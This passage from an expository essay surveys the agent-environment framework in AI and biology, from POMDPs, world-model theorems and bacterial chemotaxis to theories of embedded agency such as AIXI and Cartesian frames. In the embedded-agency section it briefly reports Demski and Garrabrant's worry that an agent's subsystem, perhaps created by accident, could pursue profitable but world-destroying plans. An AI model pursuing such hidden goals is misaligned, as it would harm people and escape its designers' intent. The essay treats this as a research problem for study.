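- He switched circles to diamonds, and diamonds to circles, at different moments during the fall. The agent's commitment to catching or avoiding came and went until very late, so there was no clear moment of decision.
- He held objects still. At a height of 75 the agent centred a circle and avoided a diamond, as it should. At 50 it did the opposite.

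The last result is the most informative because it shows that the network has no fixed response to either shape. Its reversal at 50 does no harm in a normal trial because the agent has usually centred the circle or moved away from the diamond by then. Beer concludes that categorising is a property of the whole system of brain, body and environment.

To explain the behaviour, however, he had to analyse the parts of that system separately. He calculated how fast the agent would end up moving if an object stayed fixed at each position, and then how the neurons' slowness made it overshoot. From this, he predicted that cutting one connection at the right moment would make the agent avoid circles, and it did. Zednik (2011) argues that this explanation resembles an ordinary mechanistic one, which accounts for a whole by its parts and their interactions. Beer notes that he had not yet checked whether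 other agents evolved for the same task work in the same way.

### What a POMDP can already express

Beer's equations still have a boundary between agent and environment, with $S$ carrying percepts in and $M$ carrying actions out. If one divides time into small enough steps, his network is a policy in the ordinary sense. The reversal with stationary objects is then unsurprising, because the agent receives different percepts at the two heights and a policy can respond differently to each.

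The framework can also represent acting in order to perceive. In a standard example of a POMDP, an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points and opening the other earns 10, and either ends the game. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Listening doesn't affect the tiger or the doors, so the agent does it only for the percept. Opening a door immediately has an expected score of $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45$. Listening once before opening raises this to $-7.5$, and listening until one door has three more reports of the tiger than the other raises it to about $+5$.

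Dewey's hesitating child, a fielder on the run and Beer's scanning agent all fit this scheme, so the dispute is probably about how to explain such behaviours rather than whether the framework can describe them. A POMDP states a problem without prescribing a method for solving it, although the textbook method of working out the probability of each hidden state and then choosing an action does follow the sense-think-act sequence. The critics' best evidence concerns what Russell and Norvig call an agent's program, while the framework's definitions concern what they call its function.

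### Robots without models

In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors. The bottom layer of one robot kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Another robot, Herbert, collected drinks cans at MIT. Its arm began to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and its hand closed when something came between its fingers. No central program kept a map of the room or a record of the can. Brooks held that "the world is its own best model", because a robot can always look again. He also held that all intelligent behaviour could come from such layers, without a central program.

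Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that tells against the general claim. Researchers use "world model" for anything from a video generator to a simulator, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Richens and colleagues mean an estimate of the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$. They make these assumptions:

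- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities never change.
- The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and never randomises.
- Someone can give the agent goals made up of a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth.
- For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

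Anyone who knows the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, an optimal agent ($\delta = 0$) that can handle goals of depth 51 must reveal the transition's probability to within 0.1. Guaranteeing accuracy to within 0.01 requires depth 5,001. An agent that does only half as well as possible still reveals the probability to within 0.1 if it can handle depth 101.

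The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose a worn vacuum cleaner removes dirt on only 30% of its attempts, and new dirt keeps arriving. It can meet its goal either by moving left first and then succeeding on at most $k$ of its next ten attempts, or by moving right first and then succeeding on more than $k$. If $k$ is 2, the first option has a 38% chance of success and the second 62%, so a good agent moves right. If $k$ is 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it moves left. An observer can estimate the success rate from the value of $k$ at which the agent switches. Looking again, as Brooks recommends, would not help the agent, because its first move commits it to one of the options.

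Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents that break the last assumption. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals on average, at about the rate in the theorem.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. Agents that randomise must also reveal the probabilities if $\delta$ is below one half, though the guarantee is weaker. The result holds even for an agent that sees only part of the state, or none of it, because the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states. The agent has to know these probabilities to make the right first move, but after that it can act at random and satisfy the goal without realising it.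 If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

The theorem does not apply to Brooks's robots. Herbert, for example, had one job and could not be given new goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have a model, since even a perfect agent of this kind can have a policy that gives no information about the probabilities. They say their result shows that a policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A collection of layers with no central map could therefore satisfy the theorem if it were good enough at enough goals.

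Still, this result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must model it. As Richens and colleagues point out, a policy that always takes the same action can satisfy that theorem. Their own result makes it hard to believe that an agent could be competent at many long tasks without learning how its world works.

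### Where enactivists still disagree

Enactivism, which Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch named in 1991, develops many of these criticisms into a theory of mind. It holds that seeing or touching something means knowing in practice how sensations change with movement. For example, people feel a fine texture through vibrations that depend on how fast the hand moves. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) compares this tradition with reinforcement learning. Sutton's involvement makes the paper more interesting because his own common model has a perception component that updates the agent's state before the policy acts.

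Rafiee and Sutton find similarities between reinforcement learning and enactivism. A reinforcement learner gathers its own data by acting and evaluates its actions by their consequences over time. They list POMDPs among the formal tools that capture part of the link between action and perception. They also see three differences. In most learners, perception is still a step before action. Designers treat the body as an interface, whereas enactivists think it shapes what there is to perceive. The standard of success comes from a reward function that someone else wrote, while enactivists ground it in a living thing's need to maintain itself.

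The paper borrows an example from Mariel Goddu and colleagues about a system that has learned from video that traffic lights go from green to yellow to red. The system can predict the next colour, but it has not learned what to do if the light breaks. This is a fair criticism of learning only by watching, but it applies less to the models in Richens and colleagues' theorem, which have to include the effects of the agent's own actions.

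Rafiee and Sutton admit that they have not turned the enactive ideas into anything testable. They ask what would count as a higher degree of inseparability between action and perception, and whether a software agent with tools has a body. Without answers, it is hard to say what evidence would decide the strongest enactive claim, that perceiving is itself a form of skilful action. The kittens show that animals learn perception and action together, and Beer's agent shows that one sometimes has to explain them together, but both findings are compatible with the framework. The framework would conflict with enactivism over two machines that have exactly the same policy but different bodies and inner workings. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, they are the same agent, but an enactivist could hold that only one of them perceives anything.

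## Do living things fit the framework?

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* fits the agent-environment framework about as well as any living thing does. It swims towards chemicals such as sugars and amino acids, and its percept is the amount of a chemical that binds to receptors on its surface. It has two actions, and which one it takes depends on the direction it turns its six to eight flagella, the stiff corkscrew-shaped filaments that drive it. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and the cell swims roughly straight, which biologists call a run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot and ends up facing a new direction.

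According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, the average run lasts about a second and covers 35 micrometres. A tumble lasts about a tenth of a second and turns the cell by an average of 68 degrees in a thin liquid. The cell can't control its new direction, and it can't swim straight for long because jostling water molecules can turn it by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds.

*Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* credits Howard Berg and others with showing that the bacterium finds its way by sensing changes in concentration over time rather than differences between its front and back. If the concentration has risen over the last few seconds, the cell tumbles less often, so runs in a good direction last longer.

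*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes the chemistry. An enzyme called CheA adds a phosphate group to a protein called CheY, which then makes the cell tumble. When an attractive chemical binds to a receptor, CheA becomes less active and the cell keeps running. Two other enzymes slowly add methyl groups to the receptors and remove them, so the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a few seconds ago and serves as the cell's memory. Some earlier models assumed that each tumble erases this memory, but Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri (2011), in *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember*, note that experiments do not support this.

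Suppose a cell swims along a line at 30 micrometres per second and is equally likely to head either way after a tumble. If its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the food and 1 second away from it, then one run each way, with two tumbles, takes 2.7 seconds and brings the cell 15 micrometres closer. On average, it approaches the food at about 5.6 micrometres per second, although nothing in the cell records where the food is.

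This is a POMDP in which the hidden state includes the cell's position and heading, and the policy needs a few seconds of history. The cell also illustrates Russell and Norvig's distinction between an agent's program and its function. Models of the cell's chemistry can have up to 158 equations, but *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* reports that one or two are often enough to describe what governs its movement.

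### Three conditions for agency

Describing the bacterium this way assumes that the cell is the agent, binding to a receptor is a percept, tumbling is an action and reaching food is the goal. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) object that textbook definitions take such assumptions for granted. Russell and Norvig's definition mentions perceiving and acting, and others mention goals, without explaining what makes an event an action rather than something that merely happens. Defining an action as something an agent does would be circular if an agent is already defined as something that acts.

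Barandiaran and colleagues describe an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They expect this description to be uncontroversial, and they turn it into three conditions.

The individuality condition requires a system to distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would be an agent too and would need another observer, and so on forever. This is a good argument against the view that every boundary depends on an agent to draw it. It is weaker against Abel and colleagues' view that agency depends on a reference frame, because an observer can exist and draw boundaries whether or not anyone classifies it as an agent.

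The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the system must be the source of its activity. Some theorists explain this in terms of energy. On their account, an agent gathers energy and uses it to do work, as a cell does when it pumps ions through its membrane. But a gliding bird gets almost all its energy from the wind, and it still seems to be acting when it tilts a wing to reach a target. Statistical measures of influence have trouble distinguishing someone who dives off a cliff from someone who falls off it, because their paths are nearly the same except for a split second at the edge.

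Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that an agent can sometimes change the conditions under which it interacts with its environment. To a pair of equations like Beer's, which treat the agent and the environment as coupled systems, they add a third:

$$\Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

$S$ is the agent's state, and $Q$ is the set of conditions on its interaction with the environment. During some interval $T$, the agent changes $p$, which is one or more of these conditions. For the diver, $p$ includes standing on solid ground. The diver ends that condition with a few muscle movements and then falls under gravity. The bird uses its wing in a similar way.

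The third condition is normativity, which means that the system must act according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease comes from the person who has it, but it isn't an action because it serves no norm of theirs. Barandiaran and colleagues compare several cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Interaction serves its own norm? | Agent? |
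|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if it benefits the cell | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### Self-production

Barandiaran and colleagues use autopoiesis, or self-production, to explain how one system could meet all three conditions. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea in the 1970s to describe what makes something alive. In a cell, chemical reactions produce the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of those reactions together. If either failed, the other would soon fail too.

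Self-production is supposed to supply both the boundary and the norms. The cell makes its own membrane, so no observer has to decide where the cell ends. It will also fall apart unless its reactions continue, which makes some conditions good for it and others bad, whatever anyone else wants from it. The final definition generalises this to systems that need not be alive. A system is an agent, with respect to a particular interaction with its environment, if and only if it meets these requirements:

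- It is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one of the others and supports at least one of the others. In isolation, each would tend to run down.
- The network needs certain conditions to continue, and these depend on the environment.
- The network changes the constraints on the interaction in ways that help to maintain some of its own processes.

A thermostat fails the test for agency because its parts don't keep one another going and a cold room does it no harm. Hurricanes and candle flames are harder to exclude because they do keep themselves going for a while. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) describes Di Paolo's answer that an agent must also be adaptive, meaning that it regulates its behaviour when conditions threaten it. A flame isn't adaptive because it does nothing to make up for a shortage of wax.

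Researchers disagree about what this implies for machines. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and that artificial "agents" are not and won't be proper agents. Barandiaran and colleagues think life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that a self-sustaining network could also consist of habits or patterns of brain activity. Tomczyk argues that a group of people, or a person together with a device, could meet the three conditions without being alive as a whole.

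The definition fits some ordinary biology poorly. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can hardly metabolise. Its receptors evolved because following such signals usually led to food, but a swim towards a useless chemical does nothing to maintain the cell. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, so stinging doesn't seem to count as an action of the bee. One could treat the colony as the agent instead, but then an observer has to choose the level at which to apply the definition.

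The second condition also depends partly on the observer. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often has to choose whether to describe something as a change in the conditions of an interaction or as part of the interaction itself. Their account still gives a better reason than usefulness for drawing the boundary around a cell. The agent-environment framework can use that boundary, since it needs one and any source will do. But it can't express the fact that the agent's own activity maintains the boundary, because in the framework the agent continues to exist whatever it does.

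### A memory made of slime

Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether parts of the environment that depend on an agent should count as part of the agent. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a good test case. It is a single large cell with no brain, and it leaves a thick trail of nonliving slime wherever it goes. *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments* (Reid, Latty and colleagues, 2012) tests whether it uses this trail to remember where it has been.

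Researchers first offered slime moulds a Y-shaped maze with identical food at the end of each arm. When one arm contained slime, 39 of 40 moulds chose the other arm. When both arms contained slime, the moulds crossed it and showed no preference, so they avoid slime only when they have an alternative.

The main experiment used a U-shaped barrier with sugar behind it. Sugar spread through the jelly the moulds crawled on and drew them into the U, and they had to move away from the sugar to get out. Reid and colleagues put 24 moulds on clean jelly and 24 on jelly already coated with slime, where a mould's own trail would not stand out. On clean jelly, 96% reached the sugar within 120 hours, compared with 33% on coated jelly. The moulds on coated jelly also spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already covered.

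The coating does not seem to have slowed the moulds down or hidden the smell of the sugar. The two groups moved at similar speeds, and without the barrier they reached the sugar about equally quickly, with one failure in each group. This is strong evidence that the moulds use the trail to get out of traps. The trail is a crude record, since they also avoided slime that other moulds from the same stock had left. They have internal memory too. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, describes how the tubes in a mould's body thicken near food and so record where the food was.

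In the agent-environment framework, the slime is part of the environment and touching it is a percept. A policy that avoids slime where possible needs no memory of its own, because the environment's state records where the mould has been. Martin and colleagues make the general point in their work on artifacts as memory. The experiment is therefore easy to describe in the framework, but it shows that studying only what is inside an organism's body can lead one to badly underestimate what the organism can do. Self-production doesn't settle whether the slime belongs to the mould. The mould makes the slime and depends on it to escape from traps, but the slime is a deposit rather than a process that would run down without the mould's other processes.

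### Actions that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, attack a different assumption, that the set of actions is fixed in advance. They grant that Russell and Norvig's broad definition covers organisms. Their objection is to agents that work by running an algorithm, and it starts from affordances, the opportunities that psychologists since Gibson have studied:

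1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block can drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles in its cylinders, or a tool for cracking coconuts on its corners.
2. One use doesn't follow logically from another. A paperweight has to be heavy, and knowing this tells us nothing about sharp corners.
3. An algorithm can only derive consequences from the categories and rules it starts with, so it can't discover a use that those categories leave out.
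4. Organisms do discover such uses. A person might stop a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.

Roli and colleagues conclude that some behaviour of organisms is not computable, and that AI in its current algorithmic form cannot achieve general intelligence. The earlier paper *The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) argued that set theory doesn't apply to affordances. If that is right, an agent whose actions were affordances could not have an action set.

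The obvious reply is that the framework's actions can be much smaller than uses. Suppose a robot arm has ten joints, and at each step every joint can turn either way or stay still. That gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ actions, few enough to list. There are about $10^{477}$ sequences of 100 such actions, and many of them would crack a coconut on an engine block if both were within reach. Similarly, we can list the letters of an alphabet without listing every book that people could write with them. *Lifeworld Analysis* makes the related observation that when someone improvises a tool, such as a spoon handle to prise open a lid, the object's underlying physical affordances "show through" its customary use.

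Roli and colleagues come closest to answering this when they discuss a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp. But they ask how it would know that these properties matter and that being able to push the block to the left doesn't. They think the robot could succeed only by luck if the task takes several steps and the early ones bring no sign of progress.

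This difficulty is real, but it concerns finding a good sequence of actions rather than whether the action set contains one. Organisms face it too, and Roli and colleagues don't explain how organisms overcome it beyond saying that organisms have goals and can make meaning. The third step of their argument is also weak. A program's output follows from its code and its inputs, but the inputs can come from the world, and a learning program can form categories that no programmer listed. Roli and colleagues reply that programmers still choose the variables and the measure of success. That is often true, but evolution also gave organisms their senses and many of their drives.

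Roli and colleagues also hold that nothing an algorithm does comes from the history of its internal organisation. A critic in the forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that this is an obscure way of talking about memory, which language models have in their weights and context. Even the thermostat with two thresholds has some memory, because at temperatures between them, whether the heating is on depends on which threshold was crossed last.

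The claim is hard to test because a test needs a list of correct answers. *CreativityBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can put objects to unusual uses, requires six uses of each part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies, such as cutting something with a lens from a pair of glasses. A good score would show that an agent can improvise in ways someone has already thought of. It wouldn't refute the claim that there are always further uses, though an agent can improvise well without knowing them all.

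The reply from small movements works best when the boundary between agent and environment is drawn inside the body, at the motors or the nerves. *Emergence of Organisms* describes a floor-sweeping robot that accidentally gets a dent in its chassis. The dent fits bumps in the floor near the charging sockets, so the robot can now reach the sockets faster. If the robot's actions are commands to its motors, the dent has changed the effects of its existing actions, but if they are what its body does to the floor, the robot has gained a new action.

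Even that isn't enough for growth and evolution. A tadpole has no leg muscles to command, and its distant ancestors had no muscles at all. A modeller could start with every command any descendant might use, but most of them would mean nothing for the animal being modelled. The argument from affordances shows that a list of useful actions, such as "grasp" or "open", will always leave something out, and that a modeller following a lineage will have to keep extending the interface. It doesn't show that a fixed action set is impossible for an adult animal over an afternoon.

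### Navigating gene expression and body shape

Fields and Levin (2022), in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, extend the framework to cells, tissues and organs, whereas these critics think it describes too little of life. Following William James's description of intelligence as a fixed goal with variable means, they define intelligence as competence at navigating a space, which can be any collection of states with some measure of how similar they are. An animal moves through ordinary space, a cell through possible patterns of gene activity, and a growing embryo through possible body shapes. They use Markov blankets to define the boundary between a system and its environment. On their account, a finite system's boundary can register only finitely many values, which supports the idea of a finite set of percepts and actions.

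One of Fields and Levin's main examples is a flatworm called a planarian. Barium blocks the channels through which potassium enters and leaves cells, and a planarian placed in a barium solution soon loses its head. It then grows a new head that tolerates barium, even though planarians don't meet barium in the wild. Fields and Levin ask how the cells find the right genes to adjust, since they have no time to try every combination. They suggest that the cells may treat barium as a familiar kind of problem, such as a change in the voltage across their membranes.

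Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, repeated the experiment on individual worms. The original study had pooled its worms and had not separated the effects of barium from those of growing a new head. Kapsetaki's team kept 50 worms in barium solution for 23 days, each on its own, and measured gene activity in 12 that had regrown their heads. Compared with undisturbed worms in plain water, 132 of about 39,700 genes had changed in activity. Of these, 42 had also changed in worms that had regrown from tail pieces without barium.

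If each of the 132 genes could only be on or off, there would be about $5 \times 10^{39}$ combinations, far too many for a worm to try them all. But ten of the 12 worms had arrived at one pattern, and the other two perhaps at a second. The worms were clones, and a built-in response to disturbed membranes would explain this agreement at least as well as a search would. Some worms died, and the study sampled only those that had fully recovered. Measuring a worm's gene activity also destroys the worm, so nobody has followed the changes in a single worm as it recovered.

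A critic could therefore say that "navigation" is a metaphor, as when we say that the sun rises without thinking that it acts. Roli and colleagues mention a spot of red light in a museum that seems to dodge visitors' hands, although it runs on simple feedback. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl also moves through a space towards a preferred state. Fields and Levin invite this objection by applying the same mathematics to every stable physical system and by counting implanted insulin pumps as simple robots that navigate a space. For Barandiaran and colleagues, such a pump would not be an agent, because it serves the patient's norm rather than its own.

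Fields and Levin reply that a statement about a system's goals is an engineering claim, which observers should judge by how well it helps them predict and control the system. This makes the objection testable. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* suggests checking whether a system can get around an obstacle by temporarily moving away from its goal. A dog can do this to reach food behind a fence, but a marble stuck behind a ridge cannot.

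Some tissues do well on a test of this kind. Fields and Levin describe tadpoles in which experimenters had put the eyes, jaws and other facial organs in the wrong places. The tadpoles still became largely normal frogs, because the organs moved along unusual paths and sometimes overshot and came back. This fits a fixed goal with variable means much better than a fixed set of movements. Nobody has yet shown the same for the planarians' genes. An experimenter could block some of the genes that the worms normally adjust in barium and see whether the worms find another way to grow a head that survives.

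## What changes when the agent is part of its environment?

An environment can damage an agent that is part of it. A flatworm can lose its head to a barium solution, and a cell dies if its membrane fails. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, can't be damaged this way. Its hypotheses are programs that take in its actions and return percepts, and its own calculations happen outside all of them. Arbital's AI alignment entry *Cartesian agent* contrasts such an agent with a person who drops an anvil on their own head. The anvil causes a painful percept and also smashes the brain that receives the percepts.

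AIXI can get fairly close to representing this. Some of its programs give no reward once the anvil has fallen, or stop returning percepts altogether, and an agent would leave the anvil alone if it believed one of them. A program might even describe the computer that AIXI runs on. But every such program takes the computer's actions as input from outside, so it can't represent damage to the computer changing how AIXI chooses. Arbital also mentions a mushroom that makes people think differently. AIXI would plan as if it would reason just as well after eating the mushroom as before.

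AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers. A program can approach each environment's probabilities from below, but no program can do this for AIXI's choices. If two AIXIs play a game against each other, neither has the other among its hypotheses, and neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei, a dualistic agent like AIXI, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head. He never has to think about his own brain. Emmy, an embedded agent, lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material as the rest of it. The paper groups her difficulties under four headings: decision theory, world-models, delegation and subsystems.

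Decision theory is a problem because Emmy's choice is a fact about her world. Suppose she can take a \$5 note or a \$10 note and wants as much money as possible. If she understands herself well enough to know that she will take the \$5, she assigns zero probability to taking the \$10, and calculating what she would get by taking it requires dividing by zero.

A program that reasons by proof can do even worse. Suppose it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the \$5 I get $x$, and if I take the \$10 I get $y$". If it proves such a statement with $x > y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get nothing".

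1. If there is a proof of $P$, the program will find it, given enough time, and take the \$5.
2. $P$ is then true. Its first half is obviously right, and its second half counts as true because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.
3. The program can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove that a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true.
4. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, states that anything that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement.

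The program therefore proves $P$ and takes the \$5. More computation doesn't help, because acting on the mistake makes it true. The example depends on the program's design. If the program instead compared the two amounts and took the larger, its choice would depend on which proofs it found first.

Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't store an accurate world-model. Standard Bayesian learning starts with a list of hypotheses and rules out those that don't fit the evidence, which works well if the truth is on the list. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, but an observer considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads a third of the time or two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds on the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 100 flips, a surplus of ten heads or tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of 1,024 to 1 in favour of one wrong hypothesis over the other.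 With more flips, the observer can become just as confident of the opposite.

Delegation becomes a problem because Emmy can improve herself or build a more intelligent successor. Someone who writes a chess program that plays better than they do can't check it by predicting its moves, since anyone who could predict them would play as well as the program. They need some other reason to trust it. Löb's theorem is again an obstacle, because it prevents a system that reasons by proof from consistently trusting a more powerful one. The successor also has to work out the goals of a less intelligent and perhaps inconsistent creator.

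Finally, Emmy's own parts can work against her. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and sets up a subsystem to make money for that goal. The subsystem might propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world to make more money. An agent could also create such a subsystem by accident while searching a large set of possible programs for one that performs well.

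Demski and Garrabrant argue that the best theories of rational choice describe Alexei, and that nobody has an equally good account of how Emmy could reason well. They aren't claiming that embedded agents are impossible. Real people reliably take the \$10, and every robot ever built is embedded in its environment.

### Letting the environment run the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes the most radical way to embed an agent. Orseau and Ring first store the agent's code and memory in the environment. At each step the agent proposes a new version of itself, but the environment determines which version runs next, and it may differ from the proposal. The agent no longer needs separate percepts, because the environment can write anything into its memory. Orseau and Ring then have the environment run the code as well, so the agent gets only as much computing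 time as the environment provides.

In their final definition, $\pi_t$ is the agent's code and memory at time $t$, and the value of a history is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the best available model of the universe, $u$ scores the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The formula contains no actions, so the only choice is the initial program $\pi_1$, which has a maximum length in bits. The best agent is the one whose initial program has the highest value.

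Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and it scores 1 for every step that the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can enter the square and destroy the heart. A 5 × 5 square has $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible starting patterns. In principle, one could run each pattern in the expected surroundings and keep the one whose heart survives longest on average. With a larger square, the best pattern might detect and avoid gliders.

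This agent can die, and its environment can alter it. It can also predict that people will upgrade its code, which AIXI can't do even in principle. But the boundary between agent and environment may disappear after the first step. Orseau and Ring accept that only whoever writes the initial program makes a real choice, and that the programmers are part of the universe too. They also admit that hiding the loop of percepts and actions makes it harder to reason about what an agent does, and that we know far too little about $\rho$.

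The definition ranks programs but doesn't specify how a good one would reason. If the best program deals with self-reference, it does so by whatever method works. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can be a useful theory of intelligence.

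### Reflective oracles and the grain of truth

Other researchers have kept AIXI's percepts and actions and tried to fix its inability to model agents like itself. An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what is actually going on, and its predictions of what it will observe then converge on the truth. This condition is hard to meet when agents have to predict each other. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies that the other might be using. The first player's best response may not be on the second player's list. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and so may change their best response, which may then be missing from the first player's list.

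A reflective oracle breaks this circle. It is an imaginary device that programs can query about any program, including one that queries the same oracle. Each query has the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $q$?" No device could always give a fixed, true answer. For example, a program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 50%, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either answer would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly $q$. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly 50% and a random answer is allowed.

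In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used this device to define reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include environments containing other reflective AIXIs. Reflective AIXI is also more computable than AIXI. For at least one reflective oracle, a program can keep revising its guess at each answer and will eventually settle on the right one, though nobody can tell when it has. One could therefore approximate reflective AIXI by running a program for as long as time allows.

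Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They think its main limitation is that the ideal agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat an opportunity to make itself think faster. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues still class reflective AIXI as decoupled, meaning its beliefs are about environments that do not include itself.

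### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which is uncertain about its own behaviour as well as about its environment. It considers many policies that it might be following and learns from its past actions which of them predict it best. Instead of searching through every possible future, as AIXI does, it considers only its next action and assumes that afterwards it will behave as it predicts. After history $h$ it chooses

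$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a\, Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a)$$

where $\xi$ is its model of the environment, $\zeta$ is its model of itself, and $Q$ is the total reward it expects if it takes action $a$ and then acts as $\zeta$ predicts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that this resembles human planning, since people make plans without knowing which of them they will end up following.

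In a two-turn version of Legg and Hutter's playground slide example, resting earns 1 point per turn, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down on the second turn earns 11. If the agent thinks it will slide with probability $p$ once it is at the top, climbing is worth $11p$ points and resting twice is worth 2, so it climbs if $p$ is above about 18%. At the top it always slides, because it can see that sliding earns the most, and so it learns to expect this of itself. But an agent that starts with a lower estimate may never climb, and so never learn that it would have slid.

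Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI, but they had to assume that Self-AIXI's own policy was among the policies it considered, and they didn't construct a set of policies for which this is true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* and Meulemans and colleagues both construct such a set using reflective oracles. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) instead has Self-AIXI occasionally try a random action, which would get the pessimistic agent up the slide. It proves that Self-AIXI's behaviour then becomes nearly optimal, without relying on the unjustified assumptions.

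Self-AIXI predicts its own actions, but it does not treat itself as part of its environment. It takes its actions as evidence only about its policy, and its percepts as evidence only about the environment. If the environment contained an exact copy of the agent, Self-AIXI could not use what it had learned about itself to predict the copy.

### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) keeps the separation between agent and environment but allows the same world to be divided in many ways, each giving a different Cartesian frame. A frame consists of a set $A$ of the agent's options, a set $E$ of possible states of the environment, and a function from $A \times E$ to a set of worlds $W$. It can be written as a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each state, and the resulting worlds as entries.

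In one example, a driver chooses a route, and the entries show how much she likes each outcome. The seaside road has a fine view in the sun but makes her late in the rain. The highway is always fast. She then discovers a country road that is just as fast as the highway and has a nice view in any weather.

| Route | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
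| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

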